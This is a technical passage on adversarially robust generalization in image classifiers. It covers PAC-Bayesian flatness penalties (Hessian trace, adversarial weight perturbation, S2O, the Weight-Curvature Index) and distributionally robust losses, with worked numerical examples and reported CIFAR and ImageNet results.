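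For a single weight, let $P$ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and let $Q$ be a Gaussian with mean $\theta$ and variance $s^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \tfrac12\left[\frac{\theta^2}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{s^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{s^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right].$$

With $\sigma_0 = 0.1$ and a trained weight of 0.2, the divergence is 2.0 when $s = 0.1$, 2.3 when $s = 0.05$ and 3.8 when $s = 0.01$. The divergence therefore rises as the posterior narrows, and it also rises as the weight moves away from zero.

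The bound comes in two forms. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, compare them. In the square-root form, with probability at least $1 - \tau$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every posterior satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q R_D \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q R_S + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2n/\tau)}{n}}.$$

Here $R_S$ is again the robust loss on the training sample and $R_D$ is its expected value on new data. The linear form uses a number $\beta > 0$ chosen in advance:

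$$\mathbb{E}_Q R_D \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q R_S + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + c(\tau, \beta, n).$$

For a loss between 0 and $M$, *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) gives the constant as $c = \beta M^2/(8n) + \ln(1/\tau)/\beta$. This does not cover ordinary cross-entropy, which has no maximum. A large $\beta$ shrinks the divergence term but raises the constant. With $M = 1$, 50,000 examples, a divergence of 1,000 and $\tau = 0.05$, the square-root form adds 0.57 to the training loss and the linear form with $\beta = n$ adds 0.145.

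The linear form is easier to minimise because each unit of divergence adds the same amount, $1/\beta$. If the noise in each weight is independent, the divergence is a sum with one term per weight, so to a good approximation we can choose each variance separately. Under a square root, the effect of one more unit depends on the total divergence, so we have to choose the variances together. The linear form also has a known exact minimiser, the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to $P(\theta)e^{-\beta R_S(\theta)}$. That distribution is too complicated to use for a deep network, so Wang and colleagues restrict $Q$ to Gaussians.

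### From the bound to the trace of the Hessian

The Hessian $H$ of the robust training loss is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights, $H_{jk} = \partial^2 R_S/\partial\theta_j\partial\theta_k$. Each diagonal entry measures how sharply the loss curves as one weight changes, and the trace is the sum of these entries. Wang and colleagues arrive at the trace in five steps.

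1. Take a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$ for every weight. Take a Gaussian posterior centred on the trained weights $\theta$, with its own variance $s_j^2$ for each weight.
2. Add up the single-weight divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \tfrac12\sum_j\left[\frac{\theta_j^2}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{s_j^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{s_j^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right].$$

3. Expand the robust training loss around $\theta$. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero, and the third-order term does so because the noise is symmetric. Ignoring fourth-order terms leaves

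$$\mathbb{E}_Q R_S \approx R_S(\theta) + \tfrac12\sum_j s_j^2 H_{jj}.$$

4. Put both expressions into the linear bound and set the derivative with respect to each $s_j^2$ to zero. The best variance satisfies $1/s_j^2 = 1/\sigma_0^2 + \beta H_{jj}$, so sharply curved weights get little noise. Substituting it back gives

$$R_S(\theta) + \frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2} + \frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_j \ln\left(1 + \beta\sigma_0^2 H_{jj}\right) + c.$$

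5. Replace $\ln(1 + x)$ with $x$. The factor $\beta$ cancels, and the training objective is

$$R_S(\theta) + \tfrac12\sigma_0^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H) + \frac{1}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}\sum_j \theta_j^2.$$

The last step is accurate only when $\beta\sigma_0^2 H_{jj}$ is small, and $\beta$ is often proportional to the number of training examples. With $\beta = 50{,}000$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 0.001$, a weight with a curvature of 0.1 gives $x = \beta\sigma_0^2 H_{jj} = 5$, while $\ln(1 + x)$ is 1.79. The approximation can only overestimate, because $\ln(1 + x)$ never exceeds $x$. But it undoes the optimisation in step 4, because setting every posterior variance equal to the prior variance gives the same final objective. The divergence then reduces to $\|\theta\|_2^2/(2\sigma_0^2)$.

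The other approximations are harder to control. A network's loss can curve downwards in some directions, so a low trace could come from strongly negative curvature instead of flatness. Wang and colleagues report that in practice the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is much larger in magnitude than its most negative ones. The bound also limits the average loss of randomly perturbed networks, not the loss of the unperturbed network that people deploy.

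### The top-layer penalty

A network with ten million weights has $10^{14}$ second derivatives, and Wang and colleagues found random estimates of the trace too noisy for training. They therefore penalise only the top layer, where the trace has a simple formula. Let $f$ be the list of features that enters the top layer when the input is the attacked image $x'$, and let $p_k$ be the resulting probability of class $k$. Each top-layer weight connects one feature to one class. The second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight between feature $j$ and class $k$ is $f_j^2\,p_k(1 - p_k)$, and summing over all features and classes gives

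$$\mathrm{Tr}(H_{\text{top}}) = \|f\|_2^2 \sum_k p_k(1 - p_k).$$

With a squared feature norm of 4 and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the trace is $4 \times (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09) = 1.84$. More confident probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would lower it to 0.16. The formula doesn't include the label, so a confident wrong prediction lowers the trace as much as a confident right one, and only the cross-entropy differs between them.

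The formula also treats the attacked image as fixed. When the weights change, the attacker can switch to an image with higher loss, which can only add curvature, so the true trace of the robust loss can be higher than the formula gives.

For each batch, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Attack every input with PGD.
2. Pass the attacked inputs through the network, keeping the features and the probabilities.
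3. Add $\lambda\|f\|_2^2\sum_k p_k(1 - p_k)$ to the cross-entropy on each attacked input.
4. Average over the batch, add $\gamma\|\theta\|_2^2$ and take a gradient step on all the weights.

TRADES penalises the divergence between clean and attacked predictions. With TRADES, step 3 uses the trace on the clean input plus the TRADES weight times the trace on the attacked input. This version holds the clean prediction fixed when differentiating the divergence, because Wang and colleagues found that doing so made training more stable.

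In terms of the bound, $\lambda = \sigma_0^2/2$ and $\gamma = 1/(2\beta\sigma_0^2)$. Wang and colleagues suggest a prior variance of $1/d$ for $d$ input features. Their largest ImageNet network has 1,024 features per layer, which would make $\lambda$ about 0.0005, the value that worked best for that network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The match may be partly luck, because the best values elsewhere ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01. With their $\gamma$ of 0.0001, this prior variance implies a $\beta$ of 5 million, about four times the number of training images. For a loss between 0 and 1, the constant $c$ alone would then add about 0.5 to the bound. The objective may still favour better networks, but the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

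Penalising the top layer can also flatten the layers below, since the gradient of the penalty reaches them through the features. For feed-forward ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the curvature in each layer, based on the curvature in the layer above and the size of the weights between them. Their proof leaves out cross terms between classes. For example, a lower-layer weight that raised every class's score equally would not affect the loss, but their formula would give it positive curvature. Restoring the missing terms can at most double the trace, so a similar bound still holds.

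They also trained a small three-layer network on 500 points in two interlocking crescents. After about epoch 60, penalising only the top layer reduced the trace of the whole network nearly as much as penalising every layer, although it needed a coefficient ten times as large.

### Experiments with the trace penalty

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The theorem is about feed-forward ReLU networks, so it does not cover transformers. All the networks started from weights pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The baselines included weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights, and two methods described below, adversarial weight perturbation and S2O. They measured robust accuracy with two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, so the full set might give slightly lower figures. These are the results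 for the largest network on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255.

| Method | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 75.4% | 44.1% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| Weight averaging | 75.2% | 44.3% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| S2O | 75.4% | 46.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 74.5% | 44.0% | 68.5% | 43.2% |
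| Trace penalty | 75.8% | 48.8% | 70.1% | 48.9% |

A robust accuracy of 48.9% was reportedly the state of the art for this setting in 2022. The network with 48.8% is better because its clean accuracy is 5.7 points higher. Lowering the TRADES weight from 6 to 1 gave 78.7% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy. Against $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 3, the trace penalty raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 43.5% to 47.0%, but S2O came close at 46.4%.

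The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were much less clear. These runs used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and a million extra generated images. The standard error was up to 0.5 points, and many of the differences were about that size. The trace penalty had the highest robust accuracy in three of the eight combinations of dataset, network and training loss, and adversarial weight perturbation had the highest in another three. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where adding the penalty to TRADES raised the robust accuracy of one network from 30.6% to 34.1%. The best of the other methods reached 32.1%.

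The comparison somewhat favours the trace penalty because Wang and colleagues tuned it more than the other methods. They searched over seven penalty weights and three schedules for it, five settings for adversarial weight perturbation, and none for weight averaging or S2O. The leads on ImageNet against $\ell_\infty$ attacks are probably too large for tuning alone to explain, but tuning alone could explain those on CIFAR-10. The main results also give only test accuracy, so they don't show whether the penalty narrowed the robust generalization gap or improved the fit to both training and test data.

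On ImageNet, a penalty that grew during training worked better than a constant one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty at the start can lead the network to a region where the loss is flat but high. The constant predictor is an extreme case. If its top-layer features are all zero, its top-layer trace is also zero.

The penalty needs almost no extra computation. On a large vision transformer, it lowered training speed from 5.5 to 5.2 images per second per chip and left peak memory unchanged. Adversarial weight perturbation lowered the speed to 3.7 and used 36% more memory.

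### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) replaces random changes to the weights with the worst small change. Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang proposed it in 2020, in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{v}\; R_S(\theta + v), \qquad \text{where } \|v_l\| \le \rho\|W_l\| \text{ in every layer } l.$$

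Here $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, and $v_l$ is the change to it. In practice, each training step perturbs the inputs with PGD. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the perturbed inputs, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

The link to the PAC-Bayesian bound is looser than for the trace penalty. Wu and colleagues started from the square-root form, replaced the average loss over random weight changes with the highest loss within a small region, and replaced the square root with a constant. Training therefore never reduces the divergence term. The highest loss in a region is at least as high as the average there, but Gaussian noise can fall outside the region, so the maximum may be lower than the average it replaced.

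A network with a smaller worst-case rise in loss can also have a larger average rise. At a minimum of the loss, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian determines the rise from the worst small change to the weights, while the trace determines the average rise from random ones. Suppose network A has a curvature of 1 in each of 100 directions, and network B has a curvature of 10 in one direction and zero in the other 99. The worst change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 for A and 0.05 for B. Random changes with a variance of 0.0001 in every direction raise it on average by 0.005 for A and 0.0005 for B. AWP would therefore favour A, while a trace penalty would favour B.

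AWP has performed well on convolutional networks. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding it to TRADES on CIFAR-10 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.6% to 51.7% for a ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 56.2% for a larger network. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the ResNet-18 and rose by 1.0 for the larger network. Results were worse on ImageNet, where Wang and colleagues found that AWP did not help adversarial training, and that adding it to TRADES raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 9.3.

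### S2O and correlated weights

Jin and colleagues drop the assumption that the noise in different weights is independent. Their bound, an extension of the spectral bounds on robust error, adds terms that depend on the correlation matrix $\mathbf{R}_l$ of the noise in each layer. Up to constants and logarithms, the amount by which the robust error on new data can exceed the share of training examples with an attacked margin of at most $\gamma$ is

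$$\sqrt{\frac{(B + \epsilon)^2\,\Phi\,\Big(\sum_l \|\mathbf{R}^c_l\|_2^{1/2} + \|\mathbf{R}^r_l\|_2^{1/2}\Big)^2 - \sum_l \ln\det\mathbf{R}_l}{\gamma^2 n}}.$$

As before, $\Phi$ is the spectral complexity and $B$ the largest length of a clean input. In this formula $\gamma$ is the margin, not a penalty weight. $\mathbf{R}^c_l$ measures correlations between the columns of the noise, and $\mathbf{R}^r_l$ measures correlations between its rows. For two weights with correlation $r$, $\det\mathbf{R} = 1 - r^2$, so $-\ln\det\mathbf{R}$ is 0 when $r = 0$, 0.29 when $r = 0.5$ and 1.66 when $r = 0.9$.

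Penalising these terms directly would take too much computation, so Jin and colleagues replace them in stages. They first use the squared Frobenius norm of the correlation matrix, then estimate that matrix from the inverse Hessian. They split the Hessian approximately into two factors and keep the one that depends on the features $a$ entering the layer. In the experiments they apply the penalty only to the last layer. The final objective is

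$$J + \alpha\left(\|A_x\|_F^2 + \|A_{x'}\|_F^2\right),$$

where $J$ is the adversarial training loss and $\alpha$ the penalty weight. The matrix $A$ is the inverse of $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, rescaled so that its diagonal entries are 1, for clean inputs $x$ and attacked inputs $x'$. If two features each have a mean square of 1 and their product averages 0.5, the off-diagonal entries of $A$ are $-0.5$ and the squared norm is 2.5. It falls to its minimum of 2 when the average product is zero. The penalty therefore discourages features that tend to be active together.

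The bound gives weak support for this penalty. The bound is lowest when the noise is independent, and we can choose a posterior with independent noise for any network. Reducing the correlations estimated from a network's Hessian therefore does not by itself lower the best bound available for that network. Jin and colleagues treat those correlations as a real property of the trained weights, but the main support for S2O is its empirical results.

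Unlike most papers in this area, their paper reports the robust generalization gap at several penalty weights. The gap is the difference in accuracy between training and test images under 20-step PGD. The figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

| Penalty weight | Clean test | PGD, training | PGD, test | Gap in points | AutoAttack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
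| 0 | 82.41% | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 83.22% | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.65% | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 83.43% | 60.27% | 54.59% | 5.68 | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 82.89% | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 82.54% | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

At a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap falls by 3.2 points, mostly because test accuracy rises. At 0.3 it falls by 4.4 points, but two thirds of that comes from lower training accuracy. The network trained at 0.3 has the smallest gap in the table but also the lowest AutoAttack accuracy, below that of the network with no penalty. Its PGD accuracy is 1.5 points higher than without the penalty, so an evaluation using only PGD would have missed the decline in AutoAttack accuracy.

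S2O can also supplement other methods. Adding it to TRADES and AWP together raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.7% to 52.4% for the ResNet-18 but lowered it from 56.2% to 55.9% for the larger network. On CIFAR-100 the larger network gained 1.4 points. For plain adversarial training of the ResNet-18, the penalty lengthened an epoch from 309 to 368 seconds. Using only the attacked inputs cut that to 340 seconds but lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.1 points.

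Wang and colleagues independently tested the 2022 version of S2O in adversarial training on ImageNet. It raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points for their largest transformer but not for a smaller one.

### The Weight-Curvature Index

Xu and Zhang's 2024 index combines the two penalties of the trace objective into a single number. For layers with weight matrices $W_k$ and Hessian blocks $H_k$, it is

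$$\mathrm{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}.$$

The derivation again uses the linear bound, but gives each layer its own noise variance $\sigma_k^2$, the same in the prior and the posterior. The divergence then contributes $\|W_k\|_F^2/(2\beta\sigma_k^2)$ for each layer, and the noise raises the training loss by at most $\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$ in the second-order approximation. The first falls as the variance grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

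$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\beta}}\,\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}.$$

A layer with a squared norm of 9 and a trace of 4, for instance, contributes 6 to the index. If the trace of a layer's block is negative, the formula does not give a real number. Choosing a prior variance from the trained weights would normally break the rule that the prior must be chosen before training. Xu and Zhang avoid this by allowing only a finite set of variances. They also leave out the difference in expected loss between the trained network and its randomly perturbed versions, so the index is not a complete bound on the gap.

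In adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the index roughly tracked the robust generalization gap over 200 epochs. The weight norms accounted for most of the index's changes early in training, and the trace mattered more after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Many quantities rise along with overfitting during a single run, so tracking the gap within runs does not show that the index can be used to tell which of two methods has the smaller gap.

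Xu and Zhang used the index to control the learning rate instead of adding it to the loss. They trained at a rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs and then at 0.01, adjusting the rate further whenever the index exceeded a threshold. With this schedule, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.80% at its best and 52.98% at the end of training, compared with 53.04% and 46.35% with the standard schedule.

The schedule therefore largely prevented robust overfitting, but it beat early stopping by only 0.8 points. These figures come from PGD, not AutoAttack. Thresholds from 10 to 100 gave similar results, so it is unclear how much the index contributed and how much came from lowering the learning rate late in training. Xu and Zhang acknowledge that computing the traces is demanding and that the index fluctuates widely for reasons nobody yet understands.

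### Following the posterior through training

The posteriors so far were chosen after training to suit the bound. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) instead derives the posterior from the training process. It models adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent with momentum as a discrete-time system and obtains formulas for the mean and covariance of the weights at each step. These formulas give a PAC-Bayesian bound that changes during training and covers periods when the weights have not yet settled.

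A simplified example with one weight and no momentum shows why the learning rate matters. Let the loss have curvature $h$, let each gradient include random noise of variance $q$ from the choice of batch, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$ and adds noise, so its variance changes from $v_t$ to

$$v_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)^2 v_t + \eta^2 q,$$

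and settles at $\eta q/(h(2 - \eta h))$. With $h = q = 1$, that is 0.053 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.005 at a rate of 0.01. The drop in learning rate reduces the average loss caused by the noise from 0.026 to 0.0025. But if the prior variance is 0.053 and both means are zero, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.72 for this one weight. Training fits the data more closely, and the bound on the gap grows.

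This is at least consistent with robust overfitting starting sharply after the learning rate drops. Xu and Zhang's full analysis relates robust generalization to the learning rate, the local shape of the loss and the gradient noise, and they use estimates of these quantities to explain robust overfitting. On this account, the learning rate affects overfitting through how the distribution of the weights moves and narrows, so its effect also depends on the curvature of the loss around the weights.

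They also conclude that AWP narrows the gap by suppressing the directions of greatest curvature, which fits the comparison of networks A and B. However, too strong a penalty can hinder optimisation. Similarly, in the S2O results, the gap is smallest at a penalty weight higher than the one that gives the best test accuracy.

### The rescaling objection

Flatness can change even when the network's predictions stay the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but the trace for the first layer falls by a factor of 100 and the trace for the second rises by the same factor. If both traces start at 4, their sum rises from 8 to about 400. Two networks that compute the same function, and so generalise equally well, can therefore differ greatly in flatness.

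If the top-layer trace were the only penalty, training could reduce it by rescaling the network without changing any prediction. In the worked example, dividing the features by 10 and multiplying the top-layer weights by 10 would reduce the trace from 1.84 to 0.0184. The squared weight norm in Wang and colleagues' objective limits this rescaling, because the top layer's contribution to the norm rises by a factor of 100. If rescaling affects only the top layer's two terms in the objective, the smallest sum it can produce is $2\sqrt{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\|W\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)}$, which is that layer's term in the Weight-Curvature Index multiplied by a constant.

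The other methods avoid this problem in different ways. AWP limits the change in each layer relative to the size of its weights, so rescaling a layer rescales the permitted change by the same factor. S2O divides out the scale of each feature. The Weight-Curvature Index multiplies the squared norm of each layer's weights by the corresponding trace, and rescaling changes these by reciprocal factors. In the two-layer example, with squared norms of 9 and traces of 4, the index is 12 before and after rescaling.

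The index is invariant to parameter rescaling only when the rescaling applies to whole layers, although Xu and Zhang describe it as invariant without that condition. Suppose a layer has two units, each contributing 1 to the squared norm and 1 to the trace. The layer's term is $\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 2$. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the term to $\sqrt{101 \times 1.01} = 10.1$.

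None of these adjustments accounts for the scale of the scores. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a lead of 5 on every attacked training image. Doubling the top-layer weights doubles the lead but changes no classification, so robust accuracy stays the same on both training and new data. The squared norm of the top layer rises by a factor of 4, but the trace falls by a factor of almost 150, so the layer's term in the index falls by a factor of 6 and the network looks flatter. Xu and Zhang cite studies in which flatness correlated poorly with robust generalization, and larger comparisons of flatness with other measures are relevant to how far it can be trusted when setting a penalty weight.

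## Losses that guard against sampling error and attack together

Weight perturbation prepares a network for new data by disturbing its weights. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) disturbs the data instead. It treats the training sample as one of many distributions that future data could plausibly follow, and trains against the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\, \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

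The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the distributions close to the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $n$ training examples probability $1/n$. If $\mathcal{U}$ also contains the distribution of attacked future data, the inner maximum is an upper bound on the whole robust loss, without a separate penalty. The usefulness of this bound depends on how closeness is measured and how large $\mathcal{U}$ must be to contain the attacked distribution.

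### Wasserstein distance and its penalties

Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. For a chosen order $p$, it is

$$W_p(Q, Q') = \min_{\text{plans}} \left(\mathbb{E}\,\|x - x'\|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

where a plan says how much probability goes from each $x$ to each $x'$. At $p = 1$ this is the average distance moved, and at $p = \infty$ it is the largest distance that any of the probability moves. Classification papers usually make a change of label infinitely costly, so that only inputs move.

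Two training examples each have a loss of 0.2. Moving the first input raises its loss by 3 per unit of distance, and moving the second raises its by 1. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case depends on the order.

| Limit of 0.1 on | Distances moved | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each movement ($p = \infty$) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.400 |
| Root mean square movement ($p = 2$) | 0.134 and 0.045 | 0.602 and 0.245 | 0.424 |
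| Average movement ($p = 1$) | 0.2 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.500 |

The rise in average loss is 0.1 times the average slope in the top row, the root mean square slope in the middle row and the largest slope in the bottom row. An and Gao (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, prove the general version. For $p > 1$ and a radius $\rho$, the worst case is

$$C + \rho\left(\frac1n\sum_i \|\nabla_x \ell(x_i)\|_*^q\right)^{1/q} + \text{smaller terms}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

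where $C$ is the clean training loss. The smaller terms depend on how smoothly the gradient varies and how much data lies near kinks in the loss. At $p = \infty$ the penalty is the average gradient norm, which a first-order expansion at each input also gives.

At $p = 1$ the penalty is $\rho$ times the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss between any two inputs. The worst-case loss is at most $C$ plus this penalty, and it equals that sum if an attacker can find the steepest slope starting from any example, as with the logistic loss of a linear classifier on unbounded inputs. In the earlier example with a margin of 2 and a dual norm of 3, changing each input by up to 0.1 raised the loss from 0.127 to 0.168. If only the average change is limited to 0.1, the worst case rises to 0.427. Moving 0.1% of the probability a distance of 100 already gives 0.425. A Lipschitz penalty therefore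 guards against changes that no attacker with a fixed budget per input could make.

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a common variant that replaces the limit on the attacker with a penalty on Wasserstein distance. The attacker's problem then separates into one problem for each training example. In *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) object that a well-known algorithm of this type is poorly suited to large perturbations, because it needs the level of robustness to be small enough that each of these problems has a single peak.

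### Adversarial training as a special case

With $p = \infty$ and a radius equal to the attacker's $\epsilon$, no probability mass can move further than $\epsilon$. The worst distribution moves each training example to the point within $\epsilon$ that maximises its loss, so the worst expected loss is exactly the robust training loss. Adversarial training is therefore a form of DRO, and it still overfits. The radius is only large enough to cover the attack, so it doesn't account for new images that lie further than $\epsilon$ from every training image.

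A larger radius can guard against both sampling error and the attack. If the true distribution is within $\rho_n$ of the sample and the attacker moves inputs by at most $\epsilon$, the attacked distribution is within $\rho_n + \epsilon$ of the sample, but $\rho_n$ can be very large.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance is measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The points within $t$ of one training example fill at most $(2t)^d$ of the cube, so $n$ examples cover at most $n(2t)^d$. If $t$ is chosen to make this bound one half, at least half the distribution is further than $t$ from every example, so even the average distance $W_1$ is at least $t/2$. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, $t$ is about 0.498, so $\rho_n$ is at least 0.249, about eight times the usual attack radius of 8/255. Halving $t$ would take $2^{3072}$ times as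 many examples. Real images fill far less of the cube, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but it shows why early guarantees of this kind were so conservative.

An and Gao get round this by not requiring the set to contain the true distribution. It is enough for the worst-case loss to exceed the expected loss for every model under consideration. For $p = 1$ and independent examples, they show that with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$ (where $t$ now sets the confidence level) every model satisfies

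$$\text{expected clean loss} \;\le\; C + \rho_n\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell) + O(1/n), \qquad \rho_n = \sqrt{\frac{8B^2\,(t + \ln N)}{n}}.$$

Here $B$ bounds the size of an input, and $N$ is the number of models needed to approximate the whole class to a precision of $1/n$. The radius now shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, so quadrupling the data about halves it.

The radius still depends on dimension through $N$, though. For linear classifiers with $d$ weights and a Euclidean norm of at most 1, $\ln N$ can be as large as $d\ln(1 + 2n)$, about 35,400 for CIFAR-10. At 95% confidence, the formula then gives a radius of $2.4B$, which is larger than any input. Reducing it to $0.01B$ would take about six billion examples. Tuning the radius to a small value on validation data may well produce a good regulariser, but it doesn't provide this guarantee.

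That inequality also concerns clean new data. For attacked new data at a small fixed radius, An and Gao find that the gap depends on the complexity of both the models' losses and their gradient norms. This makes sense because the average gradient norm, like the average loss, can be higher on new data than on the training set.

### Reweighting the attacked examples

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, allow for sampling error by changing how much each example counts. They first split the robust generalization gap into two parts. For example, two models are trained on independent samples. Model 2 has a loss of 0.60 on its own attacked training images. Model 1 has a loss of 1.25 on those same altered images, and 1.50 when a new attack targets model 1. The gap of 0.90 is made up of 0.65 from ordinary overfitting to a fixed set of altered images and 0.25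 from the change of target, which they call adversary shift. The shift cannot be negative, because the worst attack on model 1 raises its loss at least as much as an attack aimed at model 2.

Their theorem assumes that the trained model is also the best response to the attack it faces, which holds for convex losses but not for neural networks in general. They read the result as evidence that adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training, but it compares adversarial training with ordinary training on attacked images, so it doesn't show how the gap compares with that of ordinary training on clean images.

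They build their set of distributions in two stages.

1. Move each training example anywhere within the perturbation budget. A share $\alpha$ of the probability may move anywhere at all, which allows for corrupted training examples.
2. Reweight the result, $\hat Q$, to get any distribution $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\hat Q\,\|\,Q) \le r$.

The worst expected loss over this set is the holistic robust (HR) loss. With $\alpha = r = 0$ it is the robust training loss. To compute it for $\alpha = 0$, write $R_i$ for the attacked loss on example $i$ and $M$ for the highest loss that any possible example could have. Then

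$$\mathrm{HR} = \max_{q \ge 0}\; \sum_{i=1}^n q_i R_i + q_0 M, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{i=0}^n q_i = 1 \text{ and } \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\frac{1}{nq_i} \le r.$$

The weight $q_0$ goes to an imaginary worst example that stands for whatever the sample missed. A positive $\alpha$ lets up to that share of the sample become the imaginary example before the reweighting. Standard solvers handle the problem easily. For $r > 0$, it also reduces to a search over one number:

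$$\mathrm{HR} = \min_{a \ge M}\left[a - e^{-r}\Big(\prod_i (a - R_i)\Big)^{1/n}\right].$$

With two attacked losses of 0.2 and 1.0, $r = 0.1$ and $M = 1$, the weights become 0.287 and 0.713, and the HR loss is 0.770 instead of the plain average of 0.6. When $r$ is small and $M$ is not too high, the reweighting adds about $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of the attacked losses. Here that gives 0.179, close to the actual increase of 0.170. The loss therefore behaves like adversarial training with a penalty on how much the attacked losses vary across examples.

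Both parts of the total gap appear in

$$\mathrm{HR} - C = (R - C) + (\mathrm{HR} - R).$$

The attack on each example accounts for the attack increase, and the reweighting adds an allowance for the robust generalization gap. Suppose the attacked losses of the invented model introduced at the start have a standard deviation of 0.8. With $r = 0.1$, the allowance is about 0.36, which brings the objective to 0.96. The robust validation loss is 1.50, so the objective would need a larger $r$ to cover it.

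Training differs little from ordinary adversarial training. For each batch, the algorithm attacks the inputs with PGD, solves for the weights $q_i$ and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. On CIFAR-10 this lengthened an epoch from 2.60 to 2.75 minutes. The algorithm replaces $M$ with the highest attacked loss in the batch, which matters because the HR loss depends on $M$. In the two-example case, raising $M$ from 1 to 5 raises the HR loss from 0.770 to 1.035.

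The batch approximation can fail on Li and Li's memorising classifier. If the classifier's attacked training losses are all zero, they have no spread and the highest loss in every batch is zero, so the computed HR loss is zero. The exact formula would give $(1 - e^{-r})M$, or 0.95 for $M = 10$ and $r = 0.1$. The approximation removes the imaginary example, which is the only part of the loss that guards against memorisation.

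### What the certificate requires

The guarantee needs a safety margin $\delta > 0$. The share of corrupted training examples must be at most $\alpha - \delta$, and the perturbation budget used in training must exceed the attacker's by $\delta$. For a bounded loss,

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{HR}(\theta) \ge \text{expected loss under attack, for all } \theta\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \left(\frac4\delta\right)^{m} e^{-rn},$$

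where $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ it takes to cover every possible example. Bennouna and colleagues also prove that the loss is tight in the sense that any smaller one would fail more often for some data and some attacker.

If 100 balls of radius 0.1 cover the data, about 3,720 examples are enough for 95% confidence with $r = 0.1$. For fixed $\delta$, the required $r$ falls as $1/n$. The allowance that $r$ adds is proportional to $\sqrt r$, so the allowance falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as An and Gao's radius.

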